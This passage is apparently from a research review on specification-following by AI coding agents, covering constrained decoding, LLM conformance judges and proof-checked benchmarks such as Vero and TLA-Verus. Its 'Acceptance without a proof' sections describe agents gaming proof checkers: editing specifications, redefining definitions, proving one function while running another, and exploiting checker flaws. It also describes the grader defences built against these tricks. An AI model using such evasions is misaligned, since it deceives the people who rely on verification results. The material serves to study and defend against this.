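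None of these rules concerned architecture. The ban on direct calls between services is like the prohibitions, since obeying it leaves nothing in the code to copy. A rule that each layer must have its own folder is like the requirements, because the agent sees the folders whenever it lists its files. This might be why Dente's agents kept their layers through long sessions, but neither experiment tested this. One practical solution is to keep the rule outside the conversation. In *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), a separate tool stores the position of an obstacle and checks the robot arm's route before the arm moves. This tool was still needed with a stronger language model.

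### Language models as judges of conformance

A language model can at least try to check code against an architectural rule that exists only as prose. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) collected 980 decision records from 109 open-source projects. These records are short files in which developers note a design choice and its reasons. A search tool selected five pieces of code for each decision. One model then judged whether the code complied, did not comply, or was not enough to tell, and three other models reviewed its verdict. All four were small open models with 8 to 15 billion parameters.

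Su and colleagues checked 305 decisions by hand. The models were right in 83% to 91% of them and recognised 77% to 92% of the cases that the researchers labelled as non-compliant. A quarter of the violations that the worst model reported were false alarms. Of the 92 decisions that the researchers examined because of wrong verdicts, 39 concerned infrastructure and deployment, where the evidence often lies outside the source code.

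These figures probably make the models look somewhat better than they are. The three reviewers saw the first model's answer before giving their own, which makes agreement more likely. "Non-compliant" also included cases in which the five pieces of code showed no sign of the decision, although the relevant code might have been elsewhere in the project. Larger models may well do better, but Canedo's two judges were much larger and still agreed poorly about compliance, even though the programs were fairly small, such as those of about 1,500 lines that Sonnet wrote. A model judge can point a reviewer to likely violations, but it is not a sound check because it sometimes accepts code that breaks the rule.

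### From average influence to a guarantee

Prompting experiments can show that a description influences the code. Sonnet builds an event bus when the prompt asks for one but not by default, and the difference was large enough to show in three runs. With more runs, an experiment can also estimate how often the code follows a rule and test whether one format works better than another for a given model.

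An experiment cannot show that an agent will always follow a rule. An agent that violates a rule in 63% of runs would still complete three trials without a violation about one time in twenty. An agent with a 1% violation rate would complete 300 trials without a violation about as often, and even 1% is a lot for an agent in daily use. If each change to a program has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, independently of the others, the chance that 100 changes all follow it is only 37%. Such estimates also apply only to the model, prompt and kind of task in the experiment. A new model version, a longer session or a feature that conflicts with the rule, like the comment notification, can change the violation rate even if the specification stays the same.

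## Experiments that restrict the code as it is generated

Unlike stating a rule in the prompt, constrained decoding can make violations impossible, provided that a program can check the rule on unfinished code. The method requires the model's probability for every possible next token. Commercial services usually return only the chosen tokens, so these experiments mostly use open models, many of them small and now old.

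### One token at a time

At each step, a constraint program removes every token that would make a permitted text impossible. The system rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to 1, then draws the next token from them. The program lets the model stop only when the text is complete and permitted.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) used this method to enforce TypeScript's type rules. In one of its examples, the unfinished program ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` expects text. CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but doesn't compile because `num` has the wrong type. The type constraint rejects this continuation and allows `.toString()`, which converts the number to text. The constraint program finds valid continuations like this by searching the operations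 available on a number for a chain that ends in text. An ordinary compiler can't enforce the rules during generation because it checks finished programs and would report an error for nearly every unfinished one.

Checking the whole vocabulary at every step was so slow that every task exceeded a five-minute limit. Mündler and colleagues therefore draw a token first and check only that one. If it fails, they set its probability to zero and draw again, which gives each token the same probability as checking the whole vocabulary would. With Gemma 2 2B, their smallest model, the first token drawn passed the check in 99.4% of steps.

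### Which rules a constraint program can check

Grammar is the easiest kind of rule to enforce, because an exact procedure can check whether the text so far has a grammatical completion. A list of the functions that exist in a library is similarly simple to enforce. A ban on importing the database component would be too, although none of these experiments tested architecture rules.

Rules about meaning are harder to enforce. Suppose the task is to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the text so far is `1+2`. The constraint program must reject a plus sign next, because that would leave 2, an even number, as one of the numbers in the sum. But it must allow another digit, because `1+221` is a correct answer. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ChopChop*, handle such rules by representing all possible completions in one finite structure and removing those that break the rule.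 They enforced types on 72 short TypeScript tasks. On 10 short formulas, they also restricted models to rewrites that a fixed list of algebraic rules could prove equivalent to the original.

Restricting code as it is generated usually can't ensure full functional correctness. Nagy and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether an unfinished program has a completion that satisfies a given rule, even when every finished program is easy to check. Even an exact procedure would allow nearly everything until the model was about to return a wrong result. Almost any beginning of a sorting function, for example, can still become a correct one, because the rest of the function doesn't have to use it. A guarantee of correct output therefore has to come from a check on finished code, such as a proof.

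### How removing tokens changes the model's choices

Ideally, a constraint would preserve the relative probabilities of the permitted programs, so that a program twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. Let P(s) be the probability that the unrestricted model writes program s, and let Z be the total probability of all permitted programs. The ideal restricted distribution then gives each permitted program the probability P(s) / Z. One can sample from this distribution by generating whole programs and discarding those that aren't permitted. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is too many if the model rarely writes a permitted program.

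Removing tokens step by step produces a different distribution. If αᵢ is the total probability of the tokens that the constraint program allows at step i, the probability of a permitted program s becomes

Q(s) = P(s) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ).

Unlike Z, this product differs between programs. It is small when generating a program involves steps where the model put most of its probability on forbidden tokens, and such programs gain the most. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the accumulated distortion a "projection tax".

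*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a small example. A model writes five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely. The rule permits 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so each should have probability 1/17. At the first step, the rule allows both digits, and the model chooses 0 half the time. After a 0, it can write only zeros, so 00000 comes out with probability 1/2 and each of the other permitted strings with 1/32. In the formula, the four forced steps each have α = 1/2, and together they multiply the original 1/32 probability of 00000 by 16.

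The exact correction, which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives, uses the chance h(x) that the unrestricted model, continuing from the text x, ends with a permitted program. The next token v should have the probability

P(v | x) × h(xv) / h(x).

For a first digit of 0, this gives the correct probability, 1/2 × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17. Ordinary constrained decoding checks only whether h is zero, so it treats a beginning that almost always fails like one that always succeeds. Computing h exactly is intractable because it requires summing over every possible continuation, as *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes.

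### A banned function and its neighbour

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in real code. The model had to complete a call that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It gave a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer supports, and 19.21% to the replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`. It gave 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which raises a matrix to a power.

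Under the constraint, `matrix_power` became the most likely result, at 57.70%. This function exists but computes the wrong thing. The model starts with the token `matrix` 60.46% of the time, and the constraint program allows this because `matrix_power` also starts with that token. After `matrix_`, the model puts 99.59% of its probability on `rank`, which the constraint program removes. Most of the remainder is on `power`, and rescaling raises its probability to about 95%. The correct replacement stays at about 20% because it begins with a different token. If `matrix_rank` were the only forbidden name, the restricted distribution would give the replacement about 45% and `matrix_power` about 0.5%.

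AdapTrack reduces this problem by going back to earlier choices. When much of the probability behind a choice turns out to lie on forbidden code, it usually makes that choice again. In the example, it keeps `matrix` with a probability of just under 1%. Li and colleagues built a test to provoke the problem, using 419 functions that TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, had moved to longer names. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B wrote the correct new name in 5.97% of cases without a constraint, 10.98% with ordinary constrained decoding and 50.60% with AdapTrack. On average across four models, AdapTrack needed about 60% more calls to the model than ordinary constrained decoding. On general programming tasks, its gain over ordinary constrained decoding was only 0.6 to 5 percentage points.

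### Type rules in TypeScript

Mündler and colleagues tested their type constraint on 159 tasks from HumanEval and 384 from MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with tests. Only about 6% of the compilation errors in unrestricted code were syntax errors, so enforcing grammar alone could prevent few of them. The type constraint more than halved compilation errors on average across six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. It also raised the share of programs that passed the tests, for example from 79.6% to 81.8% for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval.

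These gains depend on applying the constraint only after a model's freely written program failed to compile. The team used this procedure because the constraint program covers only part of TypeScript. A program that doesn't compile fails its tests anyway, so the constraint could not reduce the number of programs that passed.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same constraint program to every program from the start. They ran the same six models ten times at each of three levels of randomness on HumanEval, and two of the models on 390 MBPP tasks. Unrestricted code passed the tests significantly more often in 22 of 24 comparisons, with no significant difference in the other two. At the lowest randomness, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval tasks without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Even the share of its programs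 that compiled fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%. Dente and colleagues also got less working code when the prompt included structural rules, but some of those rules added work to the task, and this constraint did not.

The main cause was that the constraint program rejected valid code. It rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without the constraint. One of these called a function, `isPalindrome`, that it defined further down, which TypeScript permits but the constraint program does not support. Under the constraint, the model wrote `is` and then completed it to `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program had correct types but gave wrong answers. In other cases, a forced substitution like this led to endless repetition. Runs that hit the time or token limit account for at most 3.5 of the ten points that Qwen lost.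 The rest came from finished but wrong programs and from crashes of the constraint program.

### Complete and incomplete constraints

To separate the effect of a constraint from the effect of its gaps, Biagiola and colleagues turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, and wrote a complete grammar for it. Three models wrote files for 100 descriptions, ten times each. The team then repeated the experiment with grammars that lacked one feature, such as the optional space before an equals sign. The percentages of files that matched the reference were:

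| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the weakest model a great deal. It made no difference to the strongest, which had syntax errors in only 0.2% of cases without any constraint, excluding files it did not finish in time. But when the optional space before an equals sign was banned, about 97% of the strongest model's runs hit the limit of 60 seconds or 512 tokens before finishing. Banning comments did no harm. This fits the formula for Q(s), in which the distortion depends on how much probability the forbidden tokens had. Models probably write that space far more often than they write comments.

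Finetuning can also adapt a model to the constraint. Biagiola and colleagues finetuned two models with a reward for TypeScript code that the constraint program accepts. Qwen's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without the constraint. For Gemma-2-2B, the gap between constrained and unconstrained scores closed mainly because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The training tasks came from the same benchmarks used to measure the result, so the benefit may be smaller on new tasks.

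### Logical specifications

In *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Previti, Vandikas and colleagues (2026) enforce logical relations between the values a model generates. The model outputs a list of variables with a value for each. Before the model chooses a value, a solver calculates which values still allow a complete solution, and the model can choose only among those.

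In their example, the model configures a laptop. An i7 or i9 processor requires at least 16 GB of memory. 16 GB of memory requires the extended battery, as does a dedicated graphics card. If the model chooses an i7, the solver removes the 8 GB option. Once the model has chosen 16 GB, only the extended battery remains, and the solver fills it in without querying the model. Every finished configuration therefore satisfies the specification.

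Previti and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b on 89 configuration, scheduling and similar problems with up to 3,189 variables. The solver took a median of 1.1% of the running time, though the team had selected problems the solver could handle. These outputs are much simpler than programs. A configuration has a fixed list of variables, so the solver can calculate exactly what remains possible, but a program can add variables, loops and functions as it grows.

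As in the matrix example, early choices can cause trouble later. If the user asks for a standard battery but the model first chooses an i7, the specification forces the extended battery. A second version of the system asks the model whether any remaining value suits the request and, if not, revises earlier choices. The team compared the two versions on 98 requests where such conflicts had occurred, using problems with at most 66 variables. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, found that 90 of the first version's results contradicted the request, compared with 14 of the second version's.

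### A guarantee about form

If the constraint program is correct and the model finishes, the result has the required form, but that can be a very weak guarantee. In one of Nagy and colleagues' experiments, CodeLlama-7B wrote an English sentence that began "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program". The grammar accepted it because a sequence of words is a valid series of function calls in the small language used in the experiment.

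*TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) compared rules of different strength in a system that searches through a tree of unfinished programs. CodeLlama-7B solved 32.3% of MBPP tasks without constraints, 34.0% with a syntax rule and 60.0% with a rule that the program must pass some of the task's tests. Tests can only be run on finished programs, so this rule mainly selects among the candidates the search produces. In a separate run without constraints, at least one of five attempts was correct on 62% of tasks, so selection alone could explain the gain.

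Whether a constraint is worth using depends on how often the model breaks the rule unaided and how much valid code the constraint rejects. A complete grammar clearly helps a small model write TOML. But with Qwen2.5 32B, the partial type constraint lowered the share of working code by ten points to prevent compilation errors that affected only about 2% of unrestricted programs. Developers can avoid most of this loss with Mündler and colleagues' procedure, which lets the model write freely, runs the real compiler and applies the constraint only when compilation fails.

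## Benchmarks in which a proof checker judges the code

A proof can establish that a finished program sorts its input, which token-by-token rules cannot do. In the benchmarks that test this approach, researchers write or review a formal specification for each task and then freeze it. The model receives the specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. If a proof checker rejects the result, the model can usually try again until it runs out of attempts or time.

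The score is the share of tasks with an accepted proof, so a correct program without one counts as a failure.

### From single functions to long proofs

The vericoding benchmark that Bursuc and colleagues released in 2025 contains 12,504 specifications. They are in Dafny, in Verus, which checks programs written in the language Rust, and in Lean, a programming language that mathematicians also use to check theorems. Nine models of the time attempted the tasks that had passed the team's quality checks:

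| Language | Specifications | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The Lean rates leave out 4,006 tasks that the team scored separately because their specifications were weaker. Dafny and Verus pass proof obligations to an automatic solver, whereas a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of the steps. But the three sets contained different problems, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the language. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses matching specifications of 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages. Gemini-3 Flash verified 56% in Dafny, 26% in Verus and 9% in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex verified 49% in Dafny, 14% in Verus and 23% in Lean. Both models did best in Dafny, but Gemini did worst in Lean and GPT did worst in Verus.

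Bursuc and colleagues also tested whether adding a description in ordinary language helps. On a set of 157 tasks, it lowered GPT-5's success rate in Dafny from 76% to 69%, and they found no significant improvement across all the models. In Canedo's experiment, a prose description changed the code a great deal, but it was the only statement of the architecture. In this benchmark, the formal specification already contains everything the checker tests, and the hard part is the proof. A description could still supply what a weak specification leaves out, but the score would not measure this.

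Later work set harder tasks. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) used 250 competition problems with specifications in Dafny. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in a single attempt, and an agent that could revise its work up to 20 times solved 56.4%. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes proofs of up to almost 10,000 lines that models helped write over several months. One proof covers Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up as many points of a network as possible. Only one of the algorithms attempted remained unfinished, after 16,658 lines.

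*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) translates system descriptions into Verus from TLA+, a notation engineers use for systems that run on many machines. It tests whether eleven models can prove properties of these descriptions, for example that a request eventually gets an answer. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro solved all 40 tasks, while the weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none. The tasks came from those that an agent running on a Claude Opus model had already proved, which makes Opus 5's perfect score less surprising. The models wrote only proofs about descriptions of systems, and nobody has yet connected these theorems to running code.

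### Forty-three repositories

Most software consists of many functions that depend on each other, and a change to one can invalidate proofs about the rest. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 43 real projects: 30 Python libraries and 13 projects already written in languages for verified software. AI agents translated them into Lean, and people reviewed each stage. The benchmark has 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove.

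One of the paper's examples is a small bank. In ordinary mathematical notation, one specification is

for all id and ledger, if accountExists(id, ledger) = false, then getBalance(id, createAccount(id, ledger)) = some 0.

In plain English, it means that if you create an account in any ledger, using any number that ledger doesn't already have, then looking up the account's balance in the new ledger must return zero rather than no balance.

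This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because the agent writes all three functions. An `accountExists` that always returns "true" would satisfy it, since the condition would never apply. A `createAccount` that erased every other account would also satisfy it. Other specifications have to rule out such programs. For the Python projects, Ye and colleagues required several interacting specifications for each function.

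The agents had 90 minutes per repository, and a repository counted as complete only if they proved every specification. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 27 of the 43 repositories, at roughly \$106 per completed repository. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, and GPT-5.5 at its normal setting and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 2 each. Opus 4.8's score partly reflects the time limit, because nearly all the specifications it left unproved were ones it had not yet attempted.

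The best agent proved 87% of the individual specifications, and the hard ones that remained kept it from completing more repositories. For a smart contract called PiggyBank, for example, every agent proved the same 17 of the 23 specifications and failed the same six. The 17 each concern a single call, such as an attempt to deposit a negative amount. The other six cover every state the contract can reach through any sequence of calls. Proving them requires an invariant that every possible call preserves, and no agent found one.

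These results probably understate what the newest models can do. Henniger and colleagues gave three programs in their specification-only language to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra, and both models met all 256 obligations. GPT 6 Astra also implemented the language's translator, with 31,823 lines of proof.

### Algorithms chosen for their proofs

In Vero's main setting, the agent may use any algorithm that satisfies the specifications. One repository solves the assignment problem, which is to give each of n workers a different job at the lowest total cost. The original library uses the Hungarian algorithm, and its Lean version is 409 lines long. Three of the four agents replaced it with 164 lines of code that list every possible assignment and pick the one with the lowest cost.

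A case with two workers shows why the replacement, a program that tries every assignment, is easier to prove correct. Worker A costs 4 for job 1 and 1 for job 2, and worker B costs 2 for job 1 and 3 for job 2. There are only two possible assignments: giving A job 1 and B job 2 costs 7, and the reverse costs 3. The program compares the two totals and returns the second assignment.

The program's proof needs one simple invariant, that the assignment kept so far costs no more than any assignment already examined. Each comparison preserves this invariant, so once the program has examined the whole list, it has kept an assignment with the lowest cost on it. The agent must also prove that the list contains every assignment, which follows by induction on the number of workers. The specification requires a result that no other assignment beats, and the program implements that requirement almost literally.

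The Hungarian algorithm is less direct. It first subtracts each row's smallest cost from every number in that row, leaving 3 and 0 for A, and 0 and 1 for B. Every assignment uses exactly one number from each row, so this lowers the cost of all assignments by the same amount, here 1 + 2 = 3. No remaining number is negative, so an assignment made up entirely of zeros must be the cheapest. Giving A job 2 and B job 1 is such an assignment.

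In larger tables the zeros often don't give each worker a separate job, for example when two workers have their only zero at the same job. The algorithm then marks rows and columns, shifts costs between them and tries again. A proof must show that none of these steps changes which assignment is cheapest, that the markings stay consistent, and that the loop finds a full set of zeros before it reaches its step limit. When the agents had to work with this algorithm, all of them proved the same 12 of the 19 specifications and missed the seven about optimal cost. With the exhaustive search, three agents proved all 19.

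The submitted program is slow because it goes through every possible assignment. For n workers there are n! assignments, which is about 3.6 million for 10 workers and 2.4 quintillion for 20. At a billion assignments per second, 20 workers would take 77 years, while a standard Hungarian algorithm needs on the order of n³ steps, or about 8,000. The program would run out of memory even sooner, because it builds the complete list of assignments first, and for 15 workers that list has 1.3 trillion entries.

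GPT-5.5 made a similar trade in a library of sorted lists. The original code finds the place for a new value by binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step. A proof has to track both ends of the range and show that every element before the range is smaller than the new value and that no element after it is. GPT-5.5 wrote a linear scan, which checks the elements in order until it meets one that isn't smaller. The scan and its proof by induction both follow the structure of a list, which is either empty or a first element followed by a shorter list.

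In a list of a million elements, binary search needs about 20 comparisons and the scan needs up to a million. GPT-5.5 also sorted by inserting one element at a time, which can take half a trillion comparisons for a million elements, while a fast method takes about 20 million. It proved all 49 specifications this way but only 24 with the original code. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 40 of the 49 with the original code, so another model could do many of the harder proofs.

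Both replacements satisfy their specifications, and their proofs are valid, but the specifications are too weak for a user who cares about speed. The checker accepts any program proved to meet its specification, however slow. An agent trying to get a proof accepted therefore has good reason to write the program that is easiest to prove correct, and the task gives it no incentive to write a faster one.

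Ye and colleagues count five substitutions: the three exhaustive searches and two cases in which agents called Lean's own merge sort, which is not necessarily slow. The sorted lists bring the total to at least six. The team looked mainly at 13 of the 39 completed runs, so there may be more. But being free to choose an algorithm did not help agents overall. In 13 cases an agent completed a repository only when it wrote the code itself, and in 17 only when it was given the code.

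In other benchmarks, too, programs that passed the proof checker could be slow. Breen and colleagues took the 127 programs that their agent had verified for easy and medium competition problems and ran them on the original contest tests. Only 38 passed, while 83 exceeded the time limit and 6 the memory limit. None failed because of a wrong answer. The algorithms and Dafny's compilation to Python both contributed to the slowness, and the test did not separate their effects. In AlgoVeri, the request named a particular algorithm, but the specification did not enforce it. A judging model rejected 12 of the 43 Dafny programs by Gemini-3 Flash that the checker had accepted, some for using simpler algorithms than requested and others for assuming what they should have proved.

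Specifications that determine every output still do not constrain how fast the code runs. Henniger and colleagues tested two models, and both wrote verified Sudoku solvers from the same specification. After one round of optimisation, Claude Fable 5.1's solver took 0.13 seconds on the hardest puzzles and GPT 6 Astra's took 47.8. The first version of GPT 6 Astra's compression program ran out of stack memory and crashed within a fraction of a second, although its proof was valid. The comparison isn't quite fair to GPT 6 Astra, which spent 33 minutes on the three programs while Claude spent 21 hours.

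Writing running time into the specification requires a formal account of how long each operation takes, which ordinary libraries don't have. As a simpler remedy, Henniger and colleagues ask the agent for a faster version once a program has passed, and they accept it only if the proofs still hold and measurements confirm the gain. Alternatively, people can choose the algorithm themselves and leave only the proof to the agent.

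### Specifications that no program can meet

An agent may fail to prove something because the specification is flawed. Vero therefore accepts proofs that the benchmark itself is flawed. An agent can prove that the reference program violates a specification, that no program can satisfy it, or that no program can satisfy a particular set of specifications together.

People had already reviewed every specification, but this audit found 38 defective ones in 9 of the 43 repositories. Mistranslated definitions caused 18 of the defects, 16 of them in one repository. Another 17 specifications lacked a necessary condition, such as a requirement that two inputs have the same length. Ye and colleagues repaired all 38 before the evaluation.

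One defect concerned Base64, an encoding that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, with "=" as filler at the end. One specification required a function that classified single characters to recognise "=" as filler. Another required it to reject every character outside the encoding's alphabet, including everything between "9" and "A" in the standard character table. The character "=" is number 61 in that table, between "9" at 57 and "A" at 65, so no function could satisfy both specifications. Each requirement looks reasonable alone, and the reviewers missed the conflict. GPT-5.5 proved the conflict in one line, and the repair exempted "=" from the second rule.

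Corrections to specifications can also be wrong. Four specifications about counting bits failed for extremely long inputs, and the team's first correction was also false. A second agent caught the mistake.

Two agents carried out the audit. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the defects, and OpenAI's Codex agent found 30, including 25 that Claude also found. If the agents had searched independently, this overlap would imply a total of 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, so few defects would remain. But both agents probably found the same easy cases, which would make the true total higher.

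The audit's larger limitation is that it misses specifications that demand too little. It detects those that demand too much, because someone can prove that programs violate them. But an agent can satisfy a weak specification with a useless program, and the result counts as a success.

Strelbytska and colleagues found an extreme example in a protocol that a group of machines uses to elect a leader. The theorem was that no two machines are ever leaders in the same term. The agent first claimed that this was false and described ten steps that ended with two leaders. A second agent, reviewing the claim, found that the first step was impossible because, with three or more machines, the rule for starting an election required the set of messages to equal two different sets at once. The first agent then proved the theorem, which is true because no machine in a group of two or more can ever become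 a candidate. The proof is valid, but it does not show that a working protocol would avoid electing two leaders in the same term.

### Acceptance without a proof

If a specification is weak, a useless program can pass with a valid proof. An agent can also get a program accepted without proving that it meets the specification, most simply by assuming the statement to be proved.

In Vero, the grader rejected 368 results, about 1.7% of the total, for relying on assumptions outside its permitted list. Typically, an agent had to prove a fact about a limited number of cases, such as the 58 characters of an encoding, and used a command that compiles the check and runs it like an ordinary program. Lean's kernel, the small core that verifies proofs, never checked the fact itself. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that such a command makes the proof depend on the compiler being correct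 as well. GPT-5.5 lost 28 of one repository's 53 specifications this way. Most of the 368 rejected results were not attempts to prove something false.

Agents can also change what they have to prove, most crudely by editing the specification. The change is harder to notice when an agent leaves the text alone but redefines something in it, such as a comparison sign, so that the statement becomes trivially true. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the checker in one project accepted 34 of 71 Lean tasks through a shortcut in a definition.

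The method that is hardest to detect is to prove one function correct and run another. Ye and colleagues found it in a shortest-path repository while developing Vero. In the proof, the agent had defined its function as whatever value satisfies the specification, which makes the theorem true by definition. The compiled program ran a separate, ordinary algorithm that the agent had proved nothing about. Its answers matched the reference on 20,440 generated networks, so testing would not have exposed the trick. A stronger specification would not have helped either, because the definition would satisfy that one too.

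Vero's grader has a defence against each method. It copies only the parts that the agent may edit into a fresh version of the repository, which discards changes made anywhere else. It then has Lean list the axioms behind each proof, and normally permits only the three standard ones. It uses fixed rules and a language model to screen the agent's new declarations for suspicious constructions. It also bans the feature that made the split function possible. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that also freezes the statement and permits only axioms on an approved list.

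Strelbytska and colleagues also protect the grading process. The agent that writes the proofs, the reviewer and a program called the gatekeeper run under separate user accounts. Only the gatekeeper can add a proof to the official version, so the agent cannot approve its own work. The gatekeeper records every verdict in a signed log that the agent cannot rewrite. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so the gatekeeper can detect a deletion.

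Changing the given code or specification does not help a model pass if the grader discards the changes. On an older benchmark, where models returned the whole file, GPT-5.6-terra made such changes in 27% of its final attempts on unsolved tasks. On the TLA-Verus tasks, where it returned only the proof and the evaluation program restored everything else, the figure was zero. The tasks differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

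### Whether the defences close the gap

Restoring the frozen text and listing the axioms are exact procedures, and together they stop the simpler evasions. Screening is less certain because it can only look for constructions that somebody has thought of. The split function passed all of Vero's checks until the team recognised it. Breen and colleagues also rely partly on a model to spot evasions that their fixed rules miss, and neither team reports how often evasions go undetected. The risk grows if developers train models against such a grader. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* warns that the models will exploit any loophole that raises the reward.

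Even with perfect screening, the specification, all the definitions it uses, and any translation remain in the trusted base. The proof in a completed Vero repository covers the Lean program but not the Python library it came from. The system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* translates Rust programs into Lean and proves statements about the translation. The team checks that the two versions behave alike only by running them on the same inputs.

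The checker can also be wrong. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that Lean 4.32.1 repaired a kernel flaw that people had found with the help of an OpenAI model. Version 4.34.0 repaired three more soundness flaws, which AI systems had found by attacking the checker. An OpenAI agent turned one of them into two different proofs of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so such a proof would let an agent "verify" any program without editing the specification or adding an axiom. Lean's developers have fixed these flaws, but accepting a model's code unread still assumes that the model can't find others. Running each proof through a second, independently written checker reduces the risk, because a false proof would then have to exploit flaws in both.

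## Studies of specifications written by the model itself

In the proof-checked benchmarks, people wrote or reviewed each specification and froze it before a model started work. Most software has no formal specification, and writing one takes time and training, so an obvious shortcut is to have the model write the specification too.

A successful proof shows less when the model also writes the specification. With a frozen specification (P, Q), the model must find a program inside the admitted set A(P, Q). If it writes both, it also chooses the set, and the checker only confirms that the program belongs to it. A program can pass easily if the set is very wide. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) use the term "vacuous verification" for cases where a trivial specification lets a program pass without solving the problem. They had seven open models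 write Dafny code and specifications for 11 contest problems, and Gemma 4-31B got 10 of the 11 past the checker. Because passing the checker doesn't show that a program solves the problem, the team also ran the programs on test inputs from uDebug, a site where competitive programmers share them.

A misunderstanding is harder to notice, because it can make the code and the specification agree. Lahiri's 2024 paper gives the example of an ambiguous request to remove duplicates. The task was to drop every element that occurs more than once, but GPT-4 kept one copy of each and wrote that into the Dafny specification. The dataset contained only specifications that Dafny could prove for the accompanying code, so the wrong reading came with a valid proof, and a human reviewer caught the mistake.

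### Measuring soundness and completeness

Researchers judge a specification by two properties. It is sound if correct programs satisfy it, and complete if wrong programs fail it. (A sound checker, by contrast, is one that accepts only conforming programs.) Some of the studies call soundness "correctness". In practice, researchers test both properties on examples, as in Lahiri's test with altered outputs. A sound specification must accept every known correct output. Given wrong outputs y′ for inputs x, they calculate

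completeness = (wrong pairs (x, y′) that Q rejects) / (all wrong pairs tried).

The postcondition `true` is perfectly sound and has a completeness of zero. The postcondition `false` rejects every wrong output, but it isn't sound.

An example from Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, shows how a reasonable-looking specification can reject almost nothing. A function must return the position of a key in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if the key is absent. The specification requires only that

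−1 ≤ result < length of the list.

For the list [3, 5, 8, 12] and the key 8, the correct answer is 2, which the specification accepts. It accepts the correct answer for every other input too, so it is sound. But for this input it also accepts the wrong answers −1, 0, 1 and 3, so its completeness on these four is zero. A function that always returns −1 satisfies it. A better specification would require the key to be absent if the result is −1, and the element at the returned position to equal the key otherwise. It would reject all four wrong answers.

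The score depends heavily on where the wrong answers come from. For whole numbers, Lahiri's 2024 tool adds or subtracts a random number between 1 and 10. If the correct answer is 2, only four of the 20 possible changes stay within the range that the weak specification allows, −1 to 3. The specification would therefore reject 80% of the altered answers on average and look fairly strong. Most later studies instead alter a correct program, for example by replacing < with ≥, and collect its wrong outputs. A faulty search program is more likely than a random change to give a wrong position inside the list, which is the kind of error the specification should catch.

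### C contracts for correct and faulty programs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested what happens when a model writes a specification for code that may be wrong. They took 500 contest problems and 1,403 C programs that people had written to solve them, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models, with their thinking modes switched off, wrote contracts in ACSL, a language for stating preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants in the comments of C code. The researchers then used the tool Frama-C to try to prove that each program met its contract.

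For the correct programs, the team varied what the model saw. It received the code alone, the problem's written requirement with the code, or the requirement with only the function's signature (its name and the types of its inputs and output). For the faulty programs, it always received the requirement and the code, and nobody told it that the code was wrong. The shares of programs with a proved contract were:

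| Programs and input | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, code only | 36.6% | 14.8% | 16.8% |
| Correct, requirement and code | 25.2% | 14.6% | 15.6% |
| Correct, requirement and signature | 10.4% | 8.2% | 9.2% |
| Faulty, requirement and code | 3.7% | 9.2% | 7.6% |

Models given only the code wrote the most provable contracts, 341 out of 1,500, compared with 277 when they were given both the requirement and the code. Nearly all of this difference comes from GPT-5.5. The comparison counts every proved contract as a success, even if it is too weak to be useful.

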